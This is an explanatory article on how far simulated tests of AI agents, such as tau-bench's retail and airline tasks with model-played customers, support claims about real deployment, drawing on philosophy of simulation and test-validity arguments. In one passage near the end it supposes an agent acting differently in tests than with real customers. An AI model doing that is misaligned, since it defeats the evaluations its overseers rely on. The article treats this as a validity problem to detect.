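# Validity of simulated environments and synthetic users in testing AI systems

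## What a simulated test of an AI system consists of

A simulated test of an AI system places the system in an artificial environment and records what it does. Language models are programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Simulated tests spread once companies began using these models as agents, which talk to a person and also take actions such as looking up an order or cancelling a flight. Testing an unproven agent on real customers is slow and can cause harm, so developers give it a made-up or copied database, imitation tools and a program that plays the customer.

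The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* broadly defines a simulation as a system that people study because they believe or hope that it behaves enough like another system for them to learn about the other one. This definition covers simulated tests of AI systems, as well as the hydraulic scale model of San Francisco Bay that the US Army Corps of Engineers built in the 1950s. Most scientific simulations, such as those of storms, imitate everything being studied, but a simulated test of an agent usually imitates only the agent's surroundings. The agent itself is real, and may be the same model that a company will release next month.

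### The parts, in one test

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), developed at the software company Sierra, is a test of this kind for customer service. The benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) has 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. The agent, the AI system being tested, does the job of a customer-service clerk. It receives a policy, a document of house rules in plain English, and a set of tools, small programs that it can call to read or change the company's records. The shop's records cover 500 invented customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and seven of the shop's fifteen tools can alter them. The database and tools together make up the simulated environment, which stands in for the real systems an agent would act on.

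A second language model, called the simulated user or synthetic user, plays the customer. In the original experiments it was OpenAI's GPT-4. Its only inputs are the conversation and written instructions that give the customer's name, wishes and sometimes temperament. The agent has no access to those instructions, so it has to find out what the customer wants through the conversation. It also has to determine from the policy which requests it may grant.

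The score is the rule that turns a finished run into a result, which in τ-bench is pass or fail. After the conversation, a program compares the database with a goal state, the state that the correct actions would have produced. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a further condition. If the instructions ask for information, the agent's messages must contain it, and the program checks this by searching for the expected text. Manners and patience do not affect the result, so an agent that exasperates the customer still passes if it meets these conditions.

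The remaining element is the target, the real situation we want to learn about from the test, which lies outside the test itself. The invented shop doesn't represent a particular real shop, so the target is whatever situation the reader of the result has in mind, such as a retailer's help line where the agent might be used.

Later benchmarks arrange the same parts differently. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), the successor τ²-bench adds a telecom domain in which the customer can also call tools, much as people who call technical support have to do some of the work on their own devices. *T1-Bench* (2026) also pairs a simulated customer with an assistant that uses tools and fixed data, but it covers a wider range of services.

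### One task, turn by turn

The customer in the first retail task is named Yusuf Rossi. According to his instructions, he has received an order containing a mechanical keyboard and a smart thermostat. He wants to exchange the keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches and the thermostat for one that works with Google Home instead of Apple HomeKit. If no full-size clicky keyboard with a coloured backlight is available, he will take one without. He is detail-oriented and wants everything settled in one go.

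The transcript in Yao and colleagues' paper begins with the customer's request for an exchange. The policy requires the agent to verify the customer's identity first, so the agent asks for identification and looks the customer up. It then reads the order and searches the stock for replacements. The policy also requires a clear yes from the customer before any change to the records. Once the customer agrees, the agent calls the exchange tool for the keyboard alone.

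This is the mistake, because the policy allows only one exchange per order and the agent should have collected both items before calling the tool. The tool records the exchange without an error and changes the status of the whole order from "delivered" to "exchange requested". When the agent calls the tool again for the thermostat, the call fails because the tool accepts only delivered orders. The final database shows an exchange of one item instead of the two in the goal state, so the run fails. It gets the same score as a run in which the agent ignored the customer altogether.

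One conversation is weak evidence, since both models generate text partly at random and a second run may go differently. Yao and colleagues therefore repeat each task and report pass^k, the chance that the agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If the agent succeeded in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The benchmark reports the average over tasks. Six successes in eight runs give a pass^1 of 0.75 and a pass^2 of 15/28, or about 0.54. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of 2024, succeeded in about 61% of single retail runs, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

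### Kinds of simulated user

Designers have more choice over the simulated user than over any other part of the test. The options differ mainly in what stays fixed when the agent does something unforeseen. For example, the agent might ask Rossi for his email address when the test's writer expected it to ask for his postcode.

A fixed script gives the simulated user the same lines in every run, whatever the agent says. If the next line is a postcode and the agent has just asked for something else, the rest of the conversation may make no sense. Scripts therefore work for testing a single reply but not for testing a conversation of several turns. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) describes a related weakness in traditional evaluation, which compared an agent's replies with reference replies written in advance. It presents simulated users as the way to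 see how an agent performs in a live exchange.

Rule-based simulated users have a fixed goal and fixed rules for replying. The best known, according to *MUSE* (2026), is the agenda-based simulator that Schatzmann and colleagues published in 2007. It keeps the customer's aims in a stack, and handwritten rules add and remove aims as the conversation proceeds. A question about the email address would put "give email address" on top of the stack, provided that somebody had written a rule for it. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) adds that such a simulator picks its next action from the current state alone, and that a model of the interaction determines which states can follow which. These users are cheap and behave the same way every time. However, *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) notes that their wording is narrow and that they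 break easily when the conversation takes an unexpected turn. Each new domain also needs its own rules.

When a prompted language model plays the customer, as in τ-bench, only the instructions are fixed. The model generates the wording of the request, the order of the details and the answers to questions that nobody anticipated. If asked for the email address, the simulated customer can at least reply that it does not remember it. However, its behaviour now comes from a model trained for a different job. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) point out that developers train assistants to be clear, complete and cooperative, while people reveal what they want bit by bit, type as little as they can and stop when they have had enough. They also found that better assistants made worse simulated users.

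To fix this, they trained a model on the user's half of the conversation. They took 384,336 real exchanges between people and ChatGPT, had GPT-4o summarise what each person wanted, and taught a small model to write the person's next message from that summary and the conversation so far. The model also learned when to end the conversation. The summary is deliberately vague, because a simulated user given no intent can't be steered towards a task, and one given a fully detailed intent just repeats its wording. The general aim therefore stays fixed, as do the habits learned from the people in the training data. On one measure of variety in opening messages, the trained model scored 94.55%, real users 94.01% and a prompted GPT-4o 74.42%.

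On coding and mathematics problems, GPT-4o's success rate as the assistant fell from 74.6% with a prompted simulated user to 57.4% with the trained one. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. They base this on how closely the trained model's language and turn-taking resemble people's, which is some evidence but not the same as having people attempt the problems. The comparison does show that changing the simulated user alone can shift a result by 17 percentage points.

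A replay test uses a real conversation instead of an invented customer. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a replay method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave. The method takes a recent conversation, deletes the old model's last answer and has the new model write another. In the accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues keep everything before that answer fixed. Every word from the user is therefore real, but the user wrote those words to a different model and never replies to the new one. Replaying a conversation like Rossi's up to the moment before the exchange would show whether a new agent puts both items into one call, but not how he would respond if it asked something the old agent never asked.

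### Why people simulate

The simplest reason to simulate users is money. Yao and colleagues report average costs per retail task of $0.38 for the agent and $0.23 for the simulated user, so one pass through all 115 tasks would cost about $70. Seshadri and colleagues gave some of these tasks to people and expected each participant to need 35 to 40 minutes for four. At that pace, one pass through the full set would take 17 to 19 hours of human time, not counting recruitment. Measuring pass^8 requires at least eight passes, which would take too long for a developer who changes the agent every day.

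Simulation also lets the designer repeat a test from the same starting point. The program restores the database, gives the same instructions and changes only one thing, such as the agent or a sentence in the policy. Real customers do not return with the same problem dozens of times. The models' wording still varies from run to run, but the designer knows what the right outcome was.

Simulation can also prevent the harm a real test might cause. An agent that can cancel orders, for example, might cancel the wrong ones. When OpenAI replayed the work of coding agents, it had another language model imitate the tools' responses, because rerunning the agents' commands on live systems would have been difficult and potentially dangerous. For some behaviours, a real experiment would be unethical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that scientists usually turn to simulation when they cannot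 run an experiment for reasons of principle, practice or ethics.

### Verification, validation and idealisation

Engineers ask two questions about a simulation. The first, called verification, is whether the program does what its designers intended. In physics, this includes checking that the computer's numbers come close to the true solutions of the equations. τ-bench has no equations, so verifying it means looking for faults in its code, data and instructions. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times to find such faults. When they later examined 40 failed runs, they still traced four to faulty instructions for the simulated user rather than to the agent. The agent's materials can also contain faults. In December 2025, Princeton withdrew one agent setup's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the setup's file of worked examples contained tasks from the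 test.

Validation is checking that the simulation matches the target well enough for the conclusion someone wants to draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's standard is "accurate enough for their intended purpose", so whether a flaw matters depends on the purpose. An overly polite simulated customer may not distort a comparison of two agents but may still ruin a forecast of how many callers will hang up. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the validity of τ-bench by keeping its agent and its score and replacing the simulated customer with 451 people.

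An idealisation is a deliberate simplification or distortion of the target, such as the rule that caused the Rossi run to fail. Yao and colleagues allow only one exchange per order, partly to keep the tasks and tools simple and partly to test whether agents gather all the information before they act. Many real shops would let a customer exchange the keyboard on Monday and the thermostat on Thursday. In such a shop, the agent would have been a little clumsy, but Rossi would have got both his items. The program works as intended, but the idealisation means that an agent can fail the test for behaviour that would have served a customer.

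The philosopher Eric Winsberg has argued that verification and validation are harder to separate than their definitions suggest, and τ-bench supports his argument. Each of its tasks is meant to have exactly one correct outcome, so an instruction ambiguous enough to make the simulated customer ask for the wrong thing is a fault to repair. Real customers are often ambiguous, though, so removing every unclear request makes the test easier to score but less like a real help line.

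An agent that passes 75% of the simulated retail tasks has solved about 86 of the 115. It might always solve the same three quarters of the tasks and never the others, in which case its pass^8 would also be 75%, or it might have a three-in-four chance at every task, in which case its pass^8 would be 10%. The success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. Seshadri and colleagues changed only that model, keeping GPT-4o as the agent, and got success rates from 67.0% to 75.9%. A score of 75% may not mean that three in four of a retailer's callers will get what they ask for, because those callers did not write the tasks and have not yet spoken to the agent, and her shop may not have the same rule about exchanges.

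## Can a simulation be written out as an argument?

Going from a 75% score in an invented shop to a claim about a retailer's callers takes an inference, and writing it out lets a reader see what it depends on. Philosophers of science had the same need with ordinary computer simulations. An astronomer may learn from a program that the planets would throw a small body off its orbit, although nobody has watched this happen. It is puzzling that she can learn about the planets by looking only at a computer.

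The philosopher Claus Beisbart argues in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?* (2012) that simulations are arguments. An astronomer, for example, starts from things she already knows, such as the planets' masses and the law of gravity, and the computer works out what follows. On this "argument view", a simulation has the same power to justify a belief as an argument that reconstructs the simulation. If the view is right, anyone who doubts a simulated result needs to check only the argument's premises and whether the conclusion follows from them.

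### From thought experiments to simulations

Beisbart took the idea from John Norton, who had defended it for thought experiments in science. In a famous example, Galileo imagines tying a light stone to a heavy one. If heavier bodies fell faster, the light stone should slow the heavy one down, but the pair should also fall faster than either stone alone because it weighs more. The assumption leads to a contradiction, so we know it is false without dropping any stones. According to Norton, we learn from such a story only because it is an argument with imagined details added. He supported this by rewriting a number of thought experiments as arguments, including some that critics had proposed as counterexamples.

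Norton's view has two parts, and Beisbart applies both to simulations. The reconstruction thesis is that every computer simulation can be rewritten as an argument with the same power to justify its conclusion. Relying on the simulation is then justified if and only if the argument is sound, meaning that its premises are true and support its conclusion. The practice thesis is that running the simulation amounts to carrying out this argument.

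Someone could accept the reconstruction thesis but reject the practice thesis. Beisbart has similar doubts about thought experiments, because the answer often comes to mind without reasoning from premises. He thinks the argument view suits simulations better, since a program only works through explicit steps.

### The pendulum

Beisbart's example is a piece of gum hanging from a ceiling. Somebody keeps pushing it, and friction slows it down. He treats it as a pendulum of length l and mass m, and writes φ for the angle between the thread and the vertical. The pendulum then obeys the equation

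φ″ = −(g/l) sin φ − (γ/m) φ′ + (f₀/(ml)) cos(ωt)

where φ′ is the angular velocity and φ″ is the rate at which that velocity changes. The first term on the right is the pull of gravity, the second is friction, and the third is the regular push. For some values of these quantities there is no formula for the solution, so scientists have a computer approximate it. The simplest way is the Euler method, which cuts time into short steps and treats the rates of change as constant during each step.

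A simpler case is short enough for a pocket calculator. Leave out the push and the friction, make the thread 1 metre long, set g to 9.81 metres per second squared, and let the pendulum go from rest at 0.2 radians, which is about 11 degrees. To find its angle 0.2 seconds later in two steps of 0.1 seconds, the argument in Beisbart's form runs as follows:

1. At the start, the angle is 0.2 radians.
2. At the start, the angular velocity is 0.
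3. Angle rule: after each step, the angle equals the old angle plus 0.1 times the old velocity.
4. Velocity rule: after each step, the velocity equals the old velocity minus 0.1 × 9.81 × the sine of the old angle.
5. Therefore, after 0.2 seconds, the angle is 0.1805 radians.

In the first step the old velocity is 0, so the angle stays at 0.2 and the velocity becomes −0.1949 radians per second. In the second step the angle becomes 0.2 − 0.1 × 0.1949, or 0.1805. If the four premises are true, the conclusion must be true.

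Beisbart gets these premises by turning each of the program's commands into a statement about the pendulum, because a command, such as "set the angle to this value", is neither true nor false. He also has to specify the units and coordinates, because the computer stores only the number 0.2, which the scientist interprets as an angle.

Rounding causes a further difficulty. Computers store a limited number of digits, so a machine adding 10¹⁰ and 10⁻¹⁰ may return 10¹⁰. Suppose a very crude machine kept two decimal places. It would store the pendulum's velocity as −0.19 and print an angle of 0.18. But the premises imply an angle of 0.1805, so they contradict the printed result and therefore can't support it.

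One repair would be to describe in the premises how the machine actually adds. Beisbart decides against this because few scientists know exactly how their computer executes a program. Instead, he weakens the conclusion to "the angle is *approximately* 0.18." This makes the argument valid again, but someone now has to know how close the approximation is. The computer doesn't print this, and Beisbart concedes that scientists can often only estimate it.

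### Which premise is wrong

An accurate solution of the same equation puts the pendulum at 0.1623 radians after 0.2 seconds, so the two-step answer of 0.1805 is too high by 0.0183, or about 11%. Rounding is not the main source of this error. Smaller steps or a better rule for calculating the angle would reduce it.

| Rule for the angle | Step (seconds) | Angle after 0.2 s (radians) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
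| Velocity constant during the step | 0.1 | 0.1805 | +0.0183 |
| Velocity constant during the step | 0.05 | 0.1709 | +0.0086 |
| Velocity constant during the step | 0.01 | 0.1639 | +0.0016 |
| Acceleration constant during the step | 0.1 | 0.1615 | −0.0008 |

The argument is valid and its starting values are true by stipulation, so the error must come from the rules for the steps. Almost all of it comes from the angle rule, which leaves the pendulum at 0.2 radians after the first tenth of a second, when it has actually swung down to 0.1903. That mistake adds 0.0097 to the final error, and the same mistake in the second step adds another 0.0089. The velocity rule is slightly wrong too, but its error reduces the total by 0.0003.

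The last row of the table uses a rule from *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments* (Beisbart and Norton, 2012) that lets the velocity change within a step and holds only the acceleration constant. The step length, starting values and velocity rule are the same as in the first row. Replacing this one premise removes about 96% of the error, which confirms the diagnosis.

In practice, scientists simulate systems whose true behaviour they can't look up, so they need to estimate the error without knowing the answer. Beisbart and Norton describe a convenient way to do this. With the Euler method, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to the step, so halving the step removes about half the error. Reducing the step from 0.1 to 0.05 changes the pendulum's angle by 0.0096, which suggests an original error of about 0.0193. The actual error is 0.0183. Beisbart and Norton call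 this kind of reasoning about how far to trust the calculation meta-analysis, and the five lines above don't include any of it.

The argument could also start from the exact equation, which is true of the idealised pendulum, and conclude that the angle is 0.1805 give or take 0.02. Beisbart considers this version reasonable but prefers to keep closer to what the computer does, and to treat the step from there to the exact equation as a further inference by the scientist. He doesn't think that a simulation has a single correct reconstruction. A person checking the result can use either version, because the error appears in both, as a false premise in one and as a margin in the other. It would be hidden only if the argument combined the exact equation with the figure of 0.1805 and no margin.

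### The general form

Beisbart moves from the pendulum to an argument scheme that he thinks fits a large class of simulations. The first premise is that certain characteristics of the target have certain values at the start. The second is that the target then changes as if somebody were applying the program's algorithm to those values. The conclusion is that, at later times, the characteristics have the values that the algorithm produces.

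The argument depends almost entirely on the "as if" premise. Gum doesn't calculate anything, so the premise can only mean that its movements match the results of the calculations. Beisbart expects the premise to break down into smaller ones about how the target works, for example that the total force on a body is the sum of three separate forces. He thinks a black-box program that predicted the outcome without such parts would probably not count as a simulation. The "as if" wording also helps him deal with simulations built on assumptions known to be false.

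The scheme lets us state exactly what a run has established, which is that if the premises hold, so does the conclusion. For example, a pendulum that moved by the two rules in steps of 0.1 seconds would be at 0.1805 radians after two steps, even though no real pendulum moves like that. Scientists often leave out the "if" when they consider the premises uncontroversial. People just as readily leave it out when they report a score from a simulated test of an AI system, which depends on premises about the customers, the tools and the tasks.

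The practice thesis is harder to defend, because nobody thinks through the premises while the machine is running. Beisbart appeals to the extended mind hypothesis of Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who hold that a person's thinking can include things outside her head. Their example is Otto, who writes down a museum's address in a notebook he always carries. They say Otto believes the museum is at that address even when he can't recall it without the notebook. Beisbart likewise treats the scientist and her computer as one system, so when the computer updates a value by a rule she endorses, the system has made a step of reasoning.

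This defence is only as strong as the hypothesis, and Beisbart concedes that the practice thesis may be true only if we stretch the word "reasoning" a little. A person deciding whether to believe a simulated result needs only the reconstruction thesis. The angle of 0.1805 is equally well supported whether the scientist and her laptop reached it by reasoning together or the laptop just calculated it.

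### Arguments or experiments

Many scientists would say they run simulations to see what happens. They set the conditions, are sometimes surprised by the results, and often call this a computer experiment. Some philosophers take the term literally. In 2009, Margaret Morrison argued that the outputs of some simulations should count as measurements, and Wendy Parker argued that a simulation study is an experiment on a programmed computer. Whether a simulation is an experiment or an argument matters because an experiment can show that our assumptions were wrong, while an argument can only show what follows from them.

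In *Are computer simulations experiments?*, Beisbart (2017) holds that an experimenter must intervene on a system and observe that same system in order to learn how it reacts. If simulations are experiments, the system must therefore be either the computer or the target being simulated.

Parker takes the computer to be the system being experimented on in a simulation. Beisbart objects that the scientist doesn't observe the computer in the relevant sense. If a printout contains the number 1.2, she may read it as the surface temperature of a simulated star in some unit, but she learns nothing from it about the voltages in the processor. She may not even know which machine ran the simulation, as when a network assigns her job to any free computer. Parker's reason was that hardware can fail and that scientists have to worry about this. Beisbart agrees that they should worry, but about the computer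 as an instrument. The possibility of hardware failure doesn't make using a computer an experiment, since a stored file may also come back damaged and opening a file is not an experiment.

The target is an even less likely candidate. A scientist who simulates the formation of galaxies doesn't manipulate or observe any galaxies. Beisbart adds what he calls the over-control argument. When Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried in 1887 to detect the earth's motion through the ether, the supposed medium of light waves, their set-up didn't determine the result in advance. To simulate their experiment, a programmer would have to assume either that the earth moves through the ether or that it doesn't, and that assumption would determine the result.

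The over-control argument relies on Beisbart's earlier claim that the assumptions of a simulation entail its results, so it can't persuade a critic who rejects that claim. Beisbart calls it the most vulnerable of his three arguments against treating a simulation as an experiment on its target. The other two, that the scientist doesn't intervene on the target and doesn't observe it, are simpler and don't presuppose that simulations are arguments.

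He also has a reply to anyone who still thinks that every simulation contains some kind of experiment. He imagines a genius who can carry out any algorithm in her head within milliseconds, making the same sorts of errors as a computer. We could use her answers for the same purposes as the computer's, and we would have the same worries about them, even though she would only be calculating. Whatever justifies our trust in a simulation must therefore be something it shares with her calculation.

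Arnold (2011), in *Tools for Evaluating the Consequences of Prior Knowledge, but no Experiments*, reaches the same conclusion by slightly different reasoning. Only experiments and measurements can produce new empirical data, operate directly on the target, or test a fundamental hypothesis. A calculation may still be more reliable than an experiment for some chemical reactions that are hard to follow in the laboratory but obey well-known laws of quantum mechanics. Arnold's practical concern is that people who think of simulations as experiments will underestimate how much they need to check them against the world.

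Beisbart suggests that simulations resemble experiments because they often *model* them. Choosing the starting values represents an intervention, and reading the output represents an observation.

A simulated test of an AI agent is only partly an experiment. In τ-bench, the testers give a real agent a task and watch what it does, and they can't derive its behaviour from the way they set up the test. By Beisbart's conditions, they are experimenting on the agent, but they don't intervene on or observe any real customers. Under Arnold's rule, a method that combines measurement with simulation remains empirical as long as the result concerns the same system that supplied the data. The testers can therefore report as an empirical result that the agent solved three quarters of the tasks in the invented shop, but they need an argument to conclude that it will satisfy three quarters of a company's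 real callers.

### Whether a simulation can tell us anything new

If a simulation is an argument, its conclusion is in some sense already contained in its premises. Arnold takes the strict view that a simulation can yield only what its premises logically imply. People can still learn from simulations, as they do from weather forecasts.

Beisbart replies that people do not believe everything that follows from what they know. Somebody who has written down a pendulum's length, its starting angle and the value of g has enough information to work out its later position, but she doesn't know that position until she or a machine calculates it. The conclusion is new in the sense that she didn't believe it before. A weather forecast may be even newer to a farmer, who has never seen the pressure readings that went into it. But those readings came from barometers, and the program added no observations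 of its own.

So a simulation can spread knowledge and draw out its consequences, but it can't correct its own assumptions. Beisbart gives the example of a cosmologist who simulates the growth of galaxies from tiny fluctuations in the early universe. The result doesn't match what she knows of the universe, so she concludes that one of her assumptions about the fluctuations was wrong. She needed the simulation to learn this, but the evidence against her assumption came from comparing the result with real galaxies. Without that comparison, she would have known only what kind of universe her assumption leads to.

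### Runs with random numbers

The pendulum program gives the same answer every time, but many simulations draw random numbers, so their answers can vary from run to run. These are called Monte Carlo simulations. They at first seem much more like experiments, since nobody can deduce how a coin will fall. The philosopher Paul Humphreys places them somewhere between experiment and numerical mathematics.

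Beisbart and Norton disagree with this view and work through a small example. The curve √(1 − x²), for x between 0 and 1, is a quarter of a circle, and its average height is π/4, or about 0.7854. Their program estimates this average by drawing random numbers between 0 and 1, calculating the height of the curve at each, and averaging the results. One series of draws gave 0.8163 after 100 draws, 0.7959 after 1,000 and 0.7851 after 10,000. Another gave 0.7733, 0.7749 and 0.7875.

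These sums make up one very long argument. A second argument explains what the result means. The 10,000 numbers are evenly spread between 0 and 1. The average height at these numbers is 0.7851. If a large set of numbers is evenly spread, the average height at them is very probably close to π/4. Therefore π/4 is very probably about 0.7851. This conclusion is probabilistic as well as approximate, whereas the pendulum's was only approximate.

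The same pattern works for physical systems. To estimate where a pollen grain drifting in a liquid is likely to end up, a program can move an imaginary grain 1,000 times at random and record its final position. That position follows from the starting point and the 1,000 random steps, but a single result is weak evidence on its own. The program therefore repeats the process for many grains, and the average of their final positions is very probably close to the expected one.

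Beisbart and Norton argue that the randomness in these simulations supplies no knowledge of the world. The random numbers can come from a physical device such as a Geiger counter or from a few lines of code, and the result will be about the same as long as the numbers follow the distribution the scientist chose beforehand. In the pollen case, for example, the distribution of the grain's movements is one of the argument's premises.

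More runs don't support that premise. If real grains drift to the left and the program's grains don't, a million simulated paths will give a very precise wrong answer. Repeated runs of τ-bench differ in one respect, because part of the variation comes from the agent. Nobody chose the distribution of the agent's behaviour beforehand, so repeating a task lets us observe it.

### Steps that nobody can follow

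An argument normally persuades us because we can follow its steps. No one can follow the billions of steps in a climate simulation, which is why Humphreys calls such simulations epistemically opaque. It is therefore unclear what use it would be to write one out as an argument.

Beisbart and Norton answer that an argument is a sequence of statements that conforms to the rules of logic, whether or not a person can follow it. Mathematics already has arguments that people cannot fully follow. Thomas Hales's 2005 proof of Kepler's conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, relied on a computer to solve about 100,000 separate problems. Twelve referees spent four years checking the proof but could not confirm that all of it was correct.

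The example shows that an argument can exist without anyone being able to survey it. But the argument's existence isn't enough, since the referees couldn't tell whether every step was right. Beisbart later conceded a similar point in *Advancing knowledge through computer simulations?* (2017), where he says that the inference alone does not give us knowledge and that we also need reasons to believe the right sort of inference took place. He notes that this need for reasons explains the practice of verification.

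Philosophers disagree about how strong the reasons have to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups Beisbart with philosophers who compare simulations to memory or other people's word, which we may trust without proof as long as everything seems to be working. John Symons and Ramón Alvarado object that we may trust a source in this way only if we have no reason to doubt it, and that simulations contain too many approximations and ad hoc adjustments to meet this condition.

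For the pendulum, at least, the output is easy to check. One can halve the step or compare the output with a case that has a known solution. For small swings, a textbook formula gives the angle as 0.2 × cos(√(g/l) × t), which is 0.1620 after 0.2 seconds. If the program printed 0.1805, its author would know that something was wrong without reading the code.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

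A weather forecast gives us knowledge only if the program started from the actual weather and its rules match how weather develops. The reconstruction includes both conditions as premises but contains no grounds for believing either. Beisbart acknowledges that his account sets aside validation.

He doesn't regard this as a threat to the argument view, because validation consists largely of reasoning, which we could write out as further arguments and add to the first. This is a fair defence of a thesis about single runs, but it leaves most of what a sceptical reader wants to know outside the thesis.

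A more awkward problem is that it may not be possible to check the premises one by one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that modellers sometimes choose equations whose errors cancel errors in the method of calculation. For example, if the pendulum program keeps its crude steps of 0.1 seconds but uses 19.0 for g instead of 9.81, it gives an angle of 0.1623 after 0.2 seconds, which is correct to four decimal places. After 0.3 seconds it gives 0.0868 when the true angle is 0.1185, a larger error than the program made with the right value of g.

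Someone who had only compared the output with a real pendulum at 0.2 seconds would have approved the program. With the argument in writing, they would have seen a premise that puts gravity at almost twice its actual strength and asked where the number came from. Writing out the argument helps people notice a suspect premise, but they need measurements to check it. We know that g is about 9.81 only because people have timed real pendulums and dropped real weights.

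## Writing a simulated test as an argument with premises

Schools were using test results to predict later performance long before AI developers were. For example, a pupil answers thirty algebra questions, and the school wants to conclude that she will cope with next year's course. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, recommends writing out such a claim as an argument that includes every inference and assumption between the pupil's answers and the conclusion. Validating the claim then means judging whether the argument is coherent and complete and whether its assumptions are plausible. A test is therefore valid only for particular claims, since the same thirty answers may support a claim about algebra but not one about physics.

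Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt this approach to machine learning and express it as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M and assumptions A together imply an inference I. Researchers define the inference they want to draw, list the conditions that would make it valid, collect evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. They often have to repeat these steps because the narrower inference needs its own conditions. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) had already applied Kane's scheme to language models, using a test of reading comprehension. In a simulated test, A must also include assumptions about the invented customers and tools.

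### Stating the conclusion and its target

Suppose the retailer reads that an agent passed 75% of its runs on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks. "It will work on my help line" is too vague to check. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, suggests describing both what was tested and what the claim is about under the same five headings, which for the retailer might look like this:

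| | τ-bench retail runs | The retailer's help line |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The agent with the benchmark's prompt and tools | The same model with her prompt and tools |
| Population | 115 written tasks | Requests from customers who open a chat |
| Conditions | Simulated customer, invented records, the benchmark's policy | Real customers, live records, her policy |
| Outcome | The database matches the goal state and the agent gave any required information | The customer gets what the policy entitles him to |
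| Period | The days of the runs | The next three months |

Both columns describe "customer service", but they differ in every row. Reynolds warns that a shared label like this is the easiest way to hide a gap in an argument. Using the table, the retailer can state a falsifiable conclusion: over the next three months, the agent will give about 75% of the customers who open a chat what they are entitled to.

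She should put it in Beisbart's conditional form, "if the premises hold, about 75% of my customers will get what they are entitled to", and then find out what the premises are.

### The six premises

One way to find them is to imagine turning the benchmark into the help line by replacing one part at a time. First she replaces the 115 tasks with her customers' requests, then the simulated customer with real people, and then the invented records and tools with her own systems. She also replaces the comparison of databases with the outcome she cares about. At each replacement the success rate might change, so she needs a premise that it would stay about the same. Two further premises concern the agent and the runs. The agent might act differently once it is dealing with real customers, even if they write exactly what the simulated ones wrote. And the 75% might be wrong to begin with, because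 something broke during the test. The whole argument is:

1. The agent passed 75% of its recorded runs.
2. Execution premise: the test ran as designed, without faults in the program, the tasks or the simulated customer's role-play.
3. Sampling premise: the tasks represent the requests that the retailer's customers will bring.
4. User premise: the simulated customers act on the agent as her customers would, in the respects that affect the result.
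5. Environment premise: the invented records and tools answer the agent's actions as her systems would, in those respects.
6. Same-behaviour premise: the agent acts in the test as it would on her help line.
7. Scoring premise: a pass tracks whether the customer gets what he is entitled to.
8. Therefore, the agent will give about 75% of her customers what they are entitled to.

The word "about" allows for chance as well as small errors in the premises. If the 115 tasks were a random sample of her customers' requests and the agent attempted each once, the 95% margin of error would be roughly 8 percentage points either way. The real rate could therefore be 68% even if all the premises were true.

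The most direct way to check the execution premise is to read transcripts. A designer can take a random sample of runs, including passes, and look for simulated customers that didn't follow their instructions or tools that crashed. She can also run each task's correct actions through the grading program to confirm that they pass.

To check the sampling premise, the retailer could sort a month of her chats by type of request and compare each type's share with its share in the benchmark. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that the agent must be independent of the test data. If its developers trained it on the published tasks, it may do worse on new ones. To check this, the retailer could have someone write new tasks of the same kinds and see whether the success rate drops.

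Testing the user premise requires real people. Zhou and colleagues replaced the simulated customer with people and changed nothing else, so any systematic change in the success rate had to come from the customers. The retailer's engineers can test the environment premise with a similar comparison that needs no customers. They send the same sequence of actions to the benchmark's tools and to a safe copy of the retailer's own system, and note where the responses differ, for example when the sequence includes a second exchange on the same order.

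To check the scoring premise, staff who know the policy can judge a sample of finished runs without seeing the scores. They should look for wrong passes as well as wrong failures. Another easy check is to score an agent that does nothing. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a finding that such agents passed 38% of airline booking tasks.

The same-behaviour premise is the hardest to check. A direct comparison requires records of the agent working in the target setting, and the retailer is running a test because she doesn't have them. She can instead search the agent's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or compare how it behaves in simulated chats and in closely matched real chats from another shop that already uses it.

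### How the premises combine

Scoring each premise and combining the scores would be convenient. Caban proposes a similar heuristic, in which total validity is at most the product of the validities of the tasks, the simulated users and the judging. If these stages preserve 70%, 80% and 75% of the signal, at most 42% remains. He does not present the formula as a theorem.

The formula is a useful reminder that several modest faults can add up to a large one, but it doesn't describe how a success rate goes wrong, because errors in a success rate can be positive or negative and can cancel out. Overly patient customers might raise the rate by five points while an overly strict score lowers it by five, and the retailer would see the correct rate despite both errors. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore treat their conditions as sufficient for an inference but not always necessary. Relying on errors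 to cancel is still a bad plan. The pendulum program, for example, got one angle right by nearly doubling gravity.

Reynolds is concerned that good evidence for each part of an argument may not be good evidence for the whole. In his invented example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. A separate study finds that lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in memos from a product that searches for the texts itself. Together, these findings don't establish that the reviewed memos are reliable. Both could be true while a fifth of the memos are defective, because the product might miss the decisive case in 20% of requests without making up any citation, and neither study measures such omissions.

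He also describes a subtler failure, in which two studies do concern the same things but an average hides a difference between systems. The user premise could fail in a similar way. Suppose researchers test ten agents and find that success rates average only two points higher with simulated customers than with people. The retailer's agent could be the only one that writes very long messages, which only simulated customers read to the end. Its success rate in simulation might then be fifteen points too high, even though the average is correct.

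### A real agent with an invented customer

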